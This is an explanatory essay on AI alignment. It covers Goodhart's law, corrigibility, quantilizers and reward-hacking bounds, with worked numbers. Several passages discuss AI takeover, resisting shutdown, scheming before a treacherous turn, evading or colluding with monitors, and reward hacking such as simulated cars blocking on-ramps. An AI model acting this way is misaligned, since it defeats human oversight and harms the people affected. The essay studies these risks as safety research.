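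The same reasoning applies to people. My ranking agrees with my neighbour's, and with my own from twenty years ago, mostly on ordinary things. Selfishness adds to the disagreement, because two people with exactly the same selfish character want different people to do well. So if extremal Goodhart shows that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless world, it seems to show that almost any person would too, given the same power. Many people will find this hard to believe and may conclude that the argument contains a mistake.

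Carlsmith himself offers one reply, that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. People share a body, a kind of brain and a long evolutionary history, so their values may agree even about options that none of them has seen. This reply implies that small enough differences are harmless, however, so anyone who makes it has to show that an AI's values would lie well outside the human range. Carlsmith doesn't think it's clear that the characters today's AI systems present are that far outside it, and says there is a case that some could come closer to certain ideals of virtue than many people do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these characters show how the systems behave with familiar options, where both writers expect good behaviour anyway.

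One could also accept the conclusion and worry about people. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains and ways of thinking, read the same blogs, and in ordinary life would support many of the same charities. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to be empty.

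We can't learn from history whether most people's values would diverge like this, because nobody has had that much power. Rulers have always needed other people, who could resist them or refuse to help. Carlsmith observes that most discussions of fragile value assume a single agent that no one else can restrain. He hasn't yet seen a very strong explanation of why a balance of power would reduce the danger, though many people feel that it would.

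He does identify some values for which small differences clearly matter less. Two agents that mainly want to prevent suffering, with slightly different ideas of what it is, could be content with the same world, because many possible worlds contain neither kind. Two agents that each want as much as possible of slightly different versions of some good thing would be harder to satisfy together, because resources spent on one version can't be spent on the other.

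The comparison with people therefore can't show that small errors are safe, but it does affect what counts as success. Anyone who would be happy for a randomly chosen stranger to decide the long-run future should also be fairly relaxed about an AI whose values differ from theirs by a similar amount. People who would be horrified have a problem even if developers align an AI perfectly, because developers would have to align it with somebody's values. As Grace says, these people should worry about more general problems than AI.

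### Options the target doesn't cover

Most of us agree with both kinds of utilitarian in everyday cases, and have never had to choose between a universe of bliss and an empty one. So an AI that wanted to follow our values might not be able to tell from them which of two very strange futures we would want.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had aligned humans with their interests. He sets aside whether this is possible and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts. He answers with seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each of whom serves the ants in a different way.

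In the first memoir, humans build bridges for an ant colony and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans carry on with these tasks because they have never studied anything else. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on vast farms. They release the anteaters beside the colonies and spear them at the last moment, and some ants get eaten. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't conceive of an anteater farm.

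Later memoirs add restrictions to prevent such things. Humans who may only pass on information can tell ants where food is, but can't explain infection to them. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognise can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but can't develop an antifungal treatment. Colonies collapse in both cases. In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred but change anything else they like, so they cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect one species on one planet. The ants might have liked to live on other planets too, but the humans' rule prevented this because the hills would have needed slight changes.

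By the seventh memoir, the humans are trying to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that certain ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact here for the Council to discover, because ants that could understand the question would have to be very different from real ants. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the humans' view of what is good for ants.

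The shortfall between the AI's choice and the best available option has a value only if the target gives every option a score. Suppose the best familiar option scores 6 and the AI chooses something unprecedented. Two ways of extending our values to the new option fit everything we have ever wanted equally well, but one gives it 9 and the other gives it 1. The shortfall is 0 under the first and 5 under the second. If nothing about us favours either one, the shortfall has no definite value, and it makes no sense to ask whether it has grown.

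The comparison with evolution hides this problem, because natural selection's criterion applies to every option. A new food either leads to more descendants or doesn't, whether or not any ancestor ever ate it. A learned reward function likewise gives a number for any input, however strange. If "training target" means what the process selects for, the gap between the target and the AI's preferences is always well defined. The target can be undefined for some options only if it means what people intend, which is the meaning that matters for whether the future goes well.

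Much of what people fear would still be clearly bad. Killing everyone is bad under every plausible way of extending human values, and we would need no exotic concepts to judge that an AI had done it. Indeterminacy mainly affects comparisons among futures in which people survive and their lives change in ways we can't yet picture. For those futures, our values may not settle whether the gap is enormous or small.

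Conitzer considers how the difficulty could be less serious if there are moral facts. A superintelligent AI may be better than we are at finding them, and its training would then only need to make it want to act on them. But we might not like what it found. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity slowly die out and filling the universe with lizards.

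The other possibility is that AI becomes cleverer than us, but not as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. With enough time and help, people might then understand any new option well enough to say whether they want it. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone could be confident of this, and points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its development. If it is true, people could extend the target to cover new options as they appear, provided the AI waits for them to decide.

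## The case that an AI need not pursue its favourite outcome

An AI that waited for people to judge each new option would often have to pass up something it wanted more. Carlsmith's main argument depends on an AI being able to do that. He argues that developers don't have to build an AI that pursues its favourite outcome, and can instead aim for one that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power, whatever it would most prefer. He makes this argument while granting, for the sake of argument, that the outcome an AI with strange drives would like best is worthless to us, and that a superintelligence working hard to bring it about would ruin the future.

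Yudkowsky calls an AI *sovereign* if it wants exactly what people would want on reflection. People could safely let such an AI shape the whole future without keeping any way to stop it. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it has imperfect values but accepts correction and shutdown, and doesn't seize power. As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is better to attempt for now, but they expect the attempt to fail. So the dispute is about whether strange drives would ruin a corrigible AI as reliably as they would ruin a sovereign one.

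### Wanting power and seizing it

An AI *goes rogue*, in Carlsmith's terms, if it does something like resisting shutdown or taking over the world. Its favourite outcome mainly affects its *ambition*, which is how much it wants the power it would gain by going rogue. Whether it goes rogue also depends on how content it is with its best non-rogue option, how averse it is to the means it would have to use, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

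A few invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose an AI scores a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on with its work at 60, and suppose its dislike of the means takes $h$ points off any attempt. If a takeover would succeed with probability $p$, the AI attempts one only if

$$100p - h > 60.$$

With an even chance of success, the AI stays at work even if $h$ is zero. As it gains abilities and $p$ approaches 1, it stays at work only if $h$ is at least 40. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but the risk of failure no longer deters it, so whether it stays at work depends much more on its aversion to the means.

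Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences would have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI only some reason to take over. He thinks they treat takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, which may be right for a superintelligence but not for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict.

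Developers can't simply avoid building ambitious AIs, because some will want AIs that pursue results over several years, such as making money for a company. Carlsmith sees less commercial demand for AIs that care about all future galaxies, and many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need only short-term aims. But at least some AIs will have reasons to want power.

An AI with exactly the right long-term goals would still have a motive to take over, because it could probably do more good by taking control than by leaving it with quarrelling humans. So even if Grace and Pope are right that training can bring an AI's drives close to ours, that alone wouldn't make the AI corrigible.

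### Rules that filter actions

Most people who refuse to lie won't tell a lie now even if their honesty will lead them to tell five later. They are judging what they are about to say, not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat going rogue in the same way, by judging the action itself instead of its results. Such an AI would obey an instruction today even if obeying led to a shutdown that prevented it from obeying any later instructions.

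Under a rule of this kind, the AI discards the forbidden actions and picks its favourite from the rest. In the earlier menu of berries, roots, a better fruit and a sucralose drink, the agent chose the drink, which scored 0 for nourishment. Given a rule against drinks without calories, it would choose the better fruit, and the shortfall would drop from 8 to 0. The drink would still be its favourite, and its ranking of the four foods would differ from the target's as much as before.

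The filter has to pick out the right actions in situations that nobody trained the AI on. To judge how hard this is, Carlsmith compares it to choosing a picture that contains a cat from a set of pictures. Image classifiers do this fairly well even on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. They don't recognise cats as we do, since someone can alter an image in ways that fool a classifier but wouldn't fool a person, but they are still reliable enough for many purposes. Carlsmith suspects that AIs could be similarly reliable at choosing, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of their instructions.

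An AI with a rule against lying only has to judge whether each action it is considering would be a lie. Small errors in its concept of lying should therefore matter less than they would if it had to search for an extreme, such as the most cat-like image possible.

Carlsmith illustrates this with two AIs. One cares about honesty, which reliably stops it from deceiving people to gain power. The other cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous, because the two concepts may also agree in the unfamiliar cases that matter, just as two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples but both refuse to join a fraud.

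One objection is that an AI will maximise its rules too. If it has learned a flawed version of honesty, the action that best fits that version could differ a lot from the most honest one. Carlsmith argues that neither action is likely to involve taking over the world, because power is useful for controlling what happens later but does little to make the present action more honest. He admits that errors in a rule are more serious when the rule has to hold back another drive that does benefit from power, as in an AI that avoids lying but also tries to make as much money as possible.

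He also says that nobody has made a good argument that corrigibility is fragile. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in an AI's rules, too small to affect its behaviour in training, would probably lead it to seize power later. Yudkowsky and Soares often argue more generally that many different goals fit the same training data. But many different concepts of a cat also fit any set of photographs, and classifiers still generally work on new ones. This weakens their argument, though a misread photograph does far less harm than one AI that takes over the world, so the standard of reliability would have to be much higher.

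Yudkowsky gives another reason to doubt that rules would survive in a very capable AI. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. He argues that powerful agents will avoid such losses and so behave as if they were maximising one consistent utility function. An agent that won't lie today, even to prevent five of its own lies tomorrow, doesn't fit that description. Carlsmith replies that this agent can still rank its options consistently on each occasion, and that time plays no part in the theorems behind the argument. The losses might also be too small to matter much. He notes that in people, charisma and energy seem to contribute far more to success than immunity to this sort of exploitation.

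He takes a simpler version of the worry more seriously. An AI that won't break the law will make less money than one that breaks it whenever it can get away with it, so an AI that tries hard to make money will look for ways around the law.

### What more options do to a rule

If an AI learns not to lie, it may find a way to take over the world that doesn't count as lying. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*, because the AI switches to the closest plan its rules still allow. Carlsmith accepts that the problem is serious when an AI has very many ways to gain power. Even an AI that followed human moral ideals perfectly would then be affected, since it could look for a virtuous way to take over.

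A growing option set can make the filter more likely to miss a dangerous route. Suppose a rule correctly forbids 99% of the dangerous routes and its mistakes are independent. With ten routes, there is a 90% chance that the rule blocks all of them ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). With a thousand, the chance is about 0.004%, and an AI that searches thoroughly will find whichever routes remain. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent. A general rule against seizing power might block a thousand variations on the same plan, whereas a list of forbidden acts might miss them all. Carlsmith hopes that an AI that understands ordinary language could learn the general rule, perhaps by following an instruction to behave corrigibly.

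The AI must also give the rule enough weight. In the earlier inequality, an AI that was certain of success stayed at work if it disliked the means by at least 40 points. If new technology raised the value it placed on a successful takeover from 100 to 1,000, the same AI would have to dislike the means by at least 940 points to stay at work. Any finite weight could therefore become too small as the options improved, unless the AI's drives were easy to satiate. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended drives may be.

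An AI that gave honesty infinite weight might spend all its effort on reducing its chance of lying, because almost anything it writes has some tiny chance of counting as a lie. An AI with several absolute rules might find that every option breaks one of them. Carlsmith concludes that the weights will have to be finite and balanced, so developers need some idea of how large the temptations will be.

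Rules can also fail when the AI builds another AI that doesn't share them, or when its understanding of the world changes so that its old concept of lying no longer applies. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter an AI's goals so that it has no reason to resist changes to them. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update without giving anything up, and this prediction determines its reward for accepting the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. The proposal extends to any new agents that the AI creates. In two experiments, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended, but both took place in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares and has very few options.

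A commenter under Carlsmith's essay doubts that training would make rules part of what an AI fundamentally wants. People feel rewarded when they think of themselves as honest or kind, so for them good conduct can be a goal in itself. The commenter expects developers to train AIs mainly to achieve results. An AI's planning would then aim at those results, and its rules would be little more than a belief that it shouldn't think disobedient thoughts. If it became clever enough, it might have such thoughts in a form its monitors couldn't interpret, or collude with an AI that was monitoring it.

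The commenter would prefer an AI whose main goal is to empower the person it works for. Its planning would then support human control instead of working against it, and an AI with a roughly correct version of the goal might want to improve that version. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, holds a similar view. Wilbin reports that Harms thinks the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be. This approach avoids the conflict between a goal and the rules that restrain it, but it also makes empowerment the target of the AI's planning. An error in the AI's idea of empowerment could then matter as much as an error in any other goal it pursued hard, unless the AI corrected itself, which the commenter isn't sure it would do.

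### Testing an AI before it has dangerous options

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable, because an AI can become more intelligent without gaining more options. Developers could make an AI more capable only in settings where it has no realistic way to go rogue, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. They would be studying the same system they later released, not a less intelligent predecessor.

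Developers could also keep training an AI on the tasks it does in the real world. If people can't check everything it does, they could review a random sample and train it on the results. The AI might then have a real chance to misbehave in any case they didn't review. But if it couldn't tell those cases from the reviewed ones, they wouldn't be outside its training distribution. Developers do something similar on a small scale when they repair current models. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how they correct early problems with further training, then fix rarer ones after release.

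Neither method removes the risk completely. Carlsmith grants that if people ever expose an AI to dangerous options, the first dangerous situation must differ in some way from the last safe one. A better opportunity to gain power also gives the AI more reason to seek it, and new tools may reveal that it never held some of its rules very firmly. Keeping the AI's ability fixed doesn't keep its options fixed, because an AI that is good at inventing things can create options after its release that its testers never considered.

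Some tasks would also be hard to train on. Developers can't wait ten years to score a ten-year plan, and people may not be able to judge work that is better than their own. Yudkowsky and Soares think these problems will leave the most important tasks far outside the training distribution. Carlsmith replies that other AIs could help people grade the work. If that works, developers can train the AI on its actual tasks. But if the graders miss a serious flaw, continual training will reinforce it. For example, a trainer might reward an AI for making her rich without noticing that she can no longer spend the money.

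Testing at each level of ability also assumes that the AI isn't preparing a treacherous turn. Carlsmith calls such preparation *scheming* and is very worried about it. One of the AI's strange drives might lead it to favour an ambitious long-term goal, and the AI might realise that obeying for now was the best way to achieve it. His plan requires developers to rule out scheming before they rely on tests of behaviour.

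When Carlsmith published the essay in his audio series in November 2025, he knew of no AI that had schemed because it realised that its favourite world was one humans would hate. AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly in pursuit of goals we can understand, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He took some comfort from this. Another commenter replied that an AI that wanted only reward would also behave well while it couldn't escape its developers' control, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could escape.

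Carlsmith concedes that relying on superintelligences with strange drives is extremely frightening. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability. If they followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots do, he thinks they could do an enormous amount of useful alignment research. One main purpose of that research would be to find an alternative to building superintelligences with drives that nobody understands. He thinks corrigibility might work even for such superintelligences, but that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

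### Limiting the search itself

Besides forbidding particular actions, developers could limit how selectively an AI chooses among the rest. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, described an agent called a *quantilizer* that is limited in this way. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

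The design starts from a *trusted distribution* $p$, which gives the probability of each action under some process that people consider fairly safe, such as asking competent traders for a plan. The quantilizer ranks these actions by its own preference $U$, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to $p$. At $q = 1$ it imitates the traders. As $q$ gets smaller, it behaves more like an agent that always picks its favourite of the actions the traders might take.

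Suppose each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that $U$ leaves out, such as the damage from a crash. The cost can be zero but not negative. If the top fraction contains an action, the quantilizer takes it with probability $Q(a) = p(a)/q$, because it has to scale up the probabilities of the actions it keeps until they sum to 1. If the top fraction doesn't contain the action, $Q(a)$ is zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So $Q(a)$ is never more than $p(a)/q$, and

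$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c].$$

The expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution if $q$ is 10%, and at most 100 times if $q$ is 1%. If one in a million traders' plans would crash the market, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% would crash it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. If crashing the market made the most money, an agent that always took its favourite plan would crash it every time.

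This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are, and however badly $U$ and the target disagree about extreme options. The number of options doesn't appear in it. If someone adds a million new options that the traders would never think of, $p$ gives them zero probability, so the quantilizer never takes them. But if the traders start using the new options, $p$ changes. The bound then limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 100 times the traders' new expected cost, which could be much higher than the old one.

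The same arithmetic also limits good results. Suppose we want a cure that the best human researchers would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding. With $q$ at 1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million. To make success likely, we would need $q$ to be around one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billionfold increase in hidden harm. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people already sometimes accomplish.

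Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains Taylor's proof that no agent with the same protection can score higher on $U$ than a quantilizer. The protection is that no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $p$. Under that limit, an agent scores highest by raising the probability of the top-ranked action as far as allowed, then that of the next, and so on until the probability runs out, as a quantilizer does.

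The protection weakens quickly over a series of choices. If an AI makes ten choices and each allows a hundredfold increase, the combined increase could reach $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$. A plan can consist of individually ordinary steps and still be one that no person would ever carry out. MIRI acknowledges this problem, and also that some distributions of ordinary-looking actions wouldn't be safe to start from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the policy, but it relies on an assumption about how the hidden costs of different decisions are related. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the idea, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

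Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take a related approach and test it on trained AI systems. They start from a *base policy*, a reasonable way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy would.

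In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when everyone's total commute is shorter, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But cars trained only to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

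Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the improvements in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows rapidly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. So if the proxy improves by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have improved too.

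For a single choice by a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction $q$ of its options, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. An agent that picks from the top half of its options improves the proxy by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the square-root term is 0.6, so the true reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. An agent that picks from the top 1% improves the proxy by about 2.7 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 6.0. The true reward may still rise, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

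The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy has no chance of doing, so it offers no guarantee about entirely new options. Developers also have to measure how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches, as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy produced blood glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up.

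Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in this simulation, the traffic simulation, a simulation of pandemic policy, a chatbot task and a small gridworld. Chatbot training usually penalises changes from the base policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. This penalty grows slowly for outputs that the base policy would almost never produce, which is a particular weakness if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw and colleagues' method penalises $\chi^2$ divergence instead. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better. They aren't comparable between rows, and those for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

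| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Usual limit | $\chi^2$ limit | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not trained |

Every policy did much worse than the base policy without a limit, and better than it with the $\chi^2$ limit. In traffic and diabetes, the limited policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation they achieved only about 11%, so staying close to the base policy prevented most of the possible improvement.

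The chatbot result needs some caution, because nobody has a formula for what people want from a chatbot. The "true" reward was the score from a reward model larger and more robust than the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on it directly, because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger model too. Each limited policy in the table also uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Developers who couldn't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, although the $\chi^2$ penalty seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than the usual one.

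## What mathematics says about a growing set of options

A quantilizer limits hidden harm by not always choosing the option it ranks highest. An agent that always chooses that option lacks this protection, and the effect of giving it more options depends on the kind of error in its drives. As more options raise the possible gain on the training target, some errors take away a small, fixed fraction of that gain, while others take away all of it. A few small models with invented numbers show the difference.

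### When every option carries some error

Suppose each option has a drive score and a target score with a correlation of 0.9, and both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with a drive score of $u$ then has an expected target score of $0.9u$.

Let $m_n$ be the expected highest score among $n$ options. The agent picks the option with the highest drive score, which averages $m_n$, so that option's target score averages $0.9m_n$. The best available target score also averages $m_n$, so the expected shortfall is $0.1m_n$.

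| Number of options | Best target score available | Target's score for the choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The shortfall triples, but so does the target's score for the agent's choice. However many options there are, the agent gets 90% of the best result available, and the two rankings disagree on 14% of pairs. Even a very poor drive, with a correlation of 0.1, would be harmless here, because the target's score for the choice would still rise from 0.15 to 0.49.

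This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it *regressional Goodhart*. An option with a very high drive score probably has both a high target score and an error in its favor, so it usually turns out worse than it looked. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to overcome, because anyone who knows the correlation can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In this model, the correction multiplies every drive score by 0.9. That makes the agent's expectations more accurate but doesn't change its choice, which was already the best one given what it knew.

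The drive does become a worse guide to the target among the options with the highest drive scores. Its correlation with the target is 0.9 over all options, but about 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top millionth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for normally distributed scores this correlation always shrinks to zero as selection gets stronger, while the target's expected score rises without limit, provided the target varies more than the error. They call this case *benign*. So someone who examined only an agent's favourite options could find almost no relation between its drives and the target, even though those options all had very high target scores.

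### When a few options are counterfeits

Now suppose one option in 10,000 is a counterfeit that scores 10 on the drive and 0 on the target. Even among a million ordinary options, the chance that any has a drive score of 10 is negligible, so the agent takes a counterfeit whenever one is available. The target's expected score for its choice is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \times 0.9\,m_n,$$

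where the first factor is the chance that there are no counterfeits among the $n$ options.

| Number of options | Chance of at least one counterfeit | Target's score for the choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.64 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.28 | 2.58 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0 | 4.86 |

The target's score rises until the agent has about 900 options and then falls. A developer who watched the agent with 10, 100 and then 500 options would see steady improvement. Measuring the correlation over all options would give little warning either, because the counterfeits lower it only from 0.900 to 0.896. A developer who inspected a thousand options at random would have a 90% chance of finding no counterfeits.

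The counterfeits do this damage because their drive scores are higher than ordinary options can reach. If they scored 4 instead of 10, adding options would first lower the target's score, to about 1.9 with 10,000 options, and then raise it, to 4.38 with a million, because by then some ordinary options would score above 4.

This breakdown among extreme options is *extremal Goodhart* again, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. The first is a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself differs at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Sucralose similarly changed the relationship between sweetness and calories.

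The second is *model insufficiency*, where one relationship holds throughout but the learner has only an approximation of it. Suppose the target's score for an amount $x$ of something is $x - x^2/100$, and a learner has only seen amounts up to 5. Over that range, the squared term reduces the score by at most 5%, so a drive for as much $x$ as possible works almost perfectly. The same drive fails once the agent can produce much more of the same thing, because the score peaks at 25 when $x$ is 50, falls to zero at 100, and is −200 at 200.

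*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating values between cases already seen) and extrapolation (guessing about cases beyond them). Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up. A quantilizer draws on typical options because they mostly avoid extremal Goodhart.

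In the counterfeit model, 0 is the average target score, so the agent with a million options does no better than one that picks at random. How bad that is depends on the options. A random pick from the answers a chatbot might normally give is an ordinary answer, which would be disappointing. But if an AI could rearrange matter however it liked, almost every option would be a world with nobody in it, so a random pick would almost certainly be catastrophic.

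### Heavy and light tails

As the option set grows, then, it matters whether the largest errors or the best target scores grow faster. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this by writing the drive's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the target's score and $X$ is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function shrinks:

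$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is.

Suppose target scores follow a standard normal distribution and the errors are independent of them. If the errors are also standard normal, the largest error and the highest target score among a million options are each about 4.9. The agent's favourite option has a fairly large error, and its target score is fairly good, averaging 3.4.

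Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, never below 1 and exceeding any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. The largest error among a million options will be around 100, but the highest target score is still about 4.9. The agent therefore takes the option with the largest error, and that option's target score is close to zero on average. Yet over all options, the drive with heavy-tailed errors correlates slightly better with the target (0.76) than the drive with normal errors (0.71). A high correlation over ordinary options therefore doesn't guarantee that the option an agent picks from a very large set will score well on the target.

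Kwa and colleagues prove general results for an agent that considers only options whose drive score is above some threshold, and picks one of those at random. Both results require the error to be independent of the target. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the expected target score for the choice returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and target scores have no upper limit, the expected target score grows without limit. (The heavy-tailed result needs a condition slightly stronger than the definition above, which most familiar heavy-tailed distributions meet.)

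"Catastrophic" is too strong a word for an outcome no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction holds only if the strong law applies or the average option is already terrible.

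Independence is unrealistic in the cases they have in mind. A factory farm produces cheap eggs partly by making hens' lives worse, so the features that raise one score lower the other. Without independence, the target score can stop growing even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which target scores are standard normal. Options with a target score between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of the target. But the highest drive scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, because those errors spread twice as widely as the target scores. Kwa and colleagues say the expected target score approaches 0 as the drive score rises, but it actually approaches 1, because mediocre options near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a very high drive score. Either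 way, the target score stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the light-tailed errors were independent.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where dependence leads to the strong version. Target scores average 1 and are never negative, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the target's score is smallest. Among options whose drive score exceeds 100, the average target score is about one ten-thousandth with one choice of tail and about a millionth with a lighter one. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise the surprising result that a lighter tail makes the target's score fall faster.

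This is less surprising when we count options instead of fixing a threshold. With the lighter tail, scores above 100 are a hundred times rarer, so an agent would need far more options to find one. For large $n$, the top option out of $n$ has an average target score of about $1/n$ with either tail, so a thousandfold increase in options cuts that average by a factor of about a thousand.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

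Chatbot training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. For a new policy $P$ and a base policy $Q$, this divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail to keep the chatbot among ordinary answers, where the reward's errors are small. A policy can then get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score.

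Suppose the base model's answers have a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves just like the base model, has an average reward about 15 points higher. Its KL divergence is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\log 0.99 \approx 0.15.$$

A policy could get the same 15 points by producing answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, and its KL divergence would be only 0.0003. Making these answers rarer and their rewards more extreme can make the penalty arbitrarily small. Since the policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, people get answers of nearly the same quality as before, despite the much higher reward.

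If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, a policy with a 1% chance of scoring above 1,000 would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, so even a small penalty would rule it out. The $\chi^2$ divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend also works better against heavy tails like the one above. With that tail, it would be about 100,000 for the policy aimed above 1,000 and 100 million for the one aimed above a million, so the more extreme policy gets the larger penalty.

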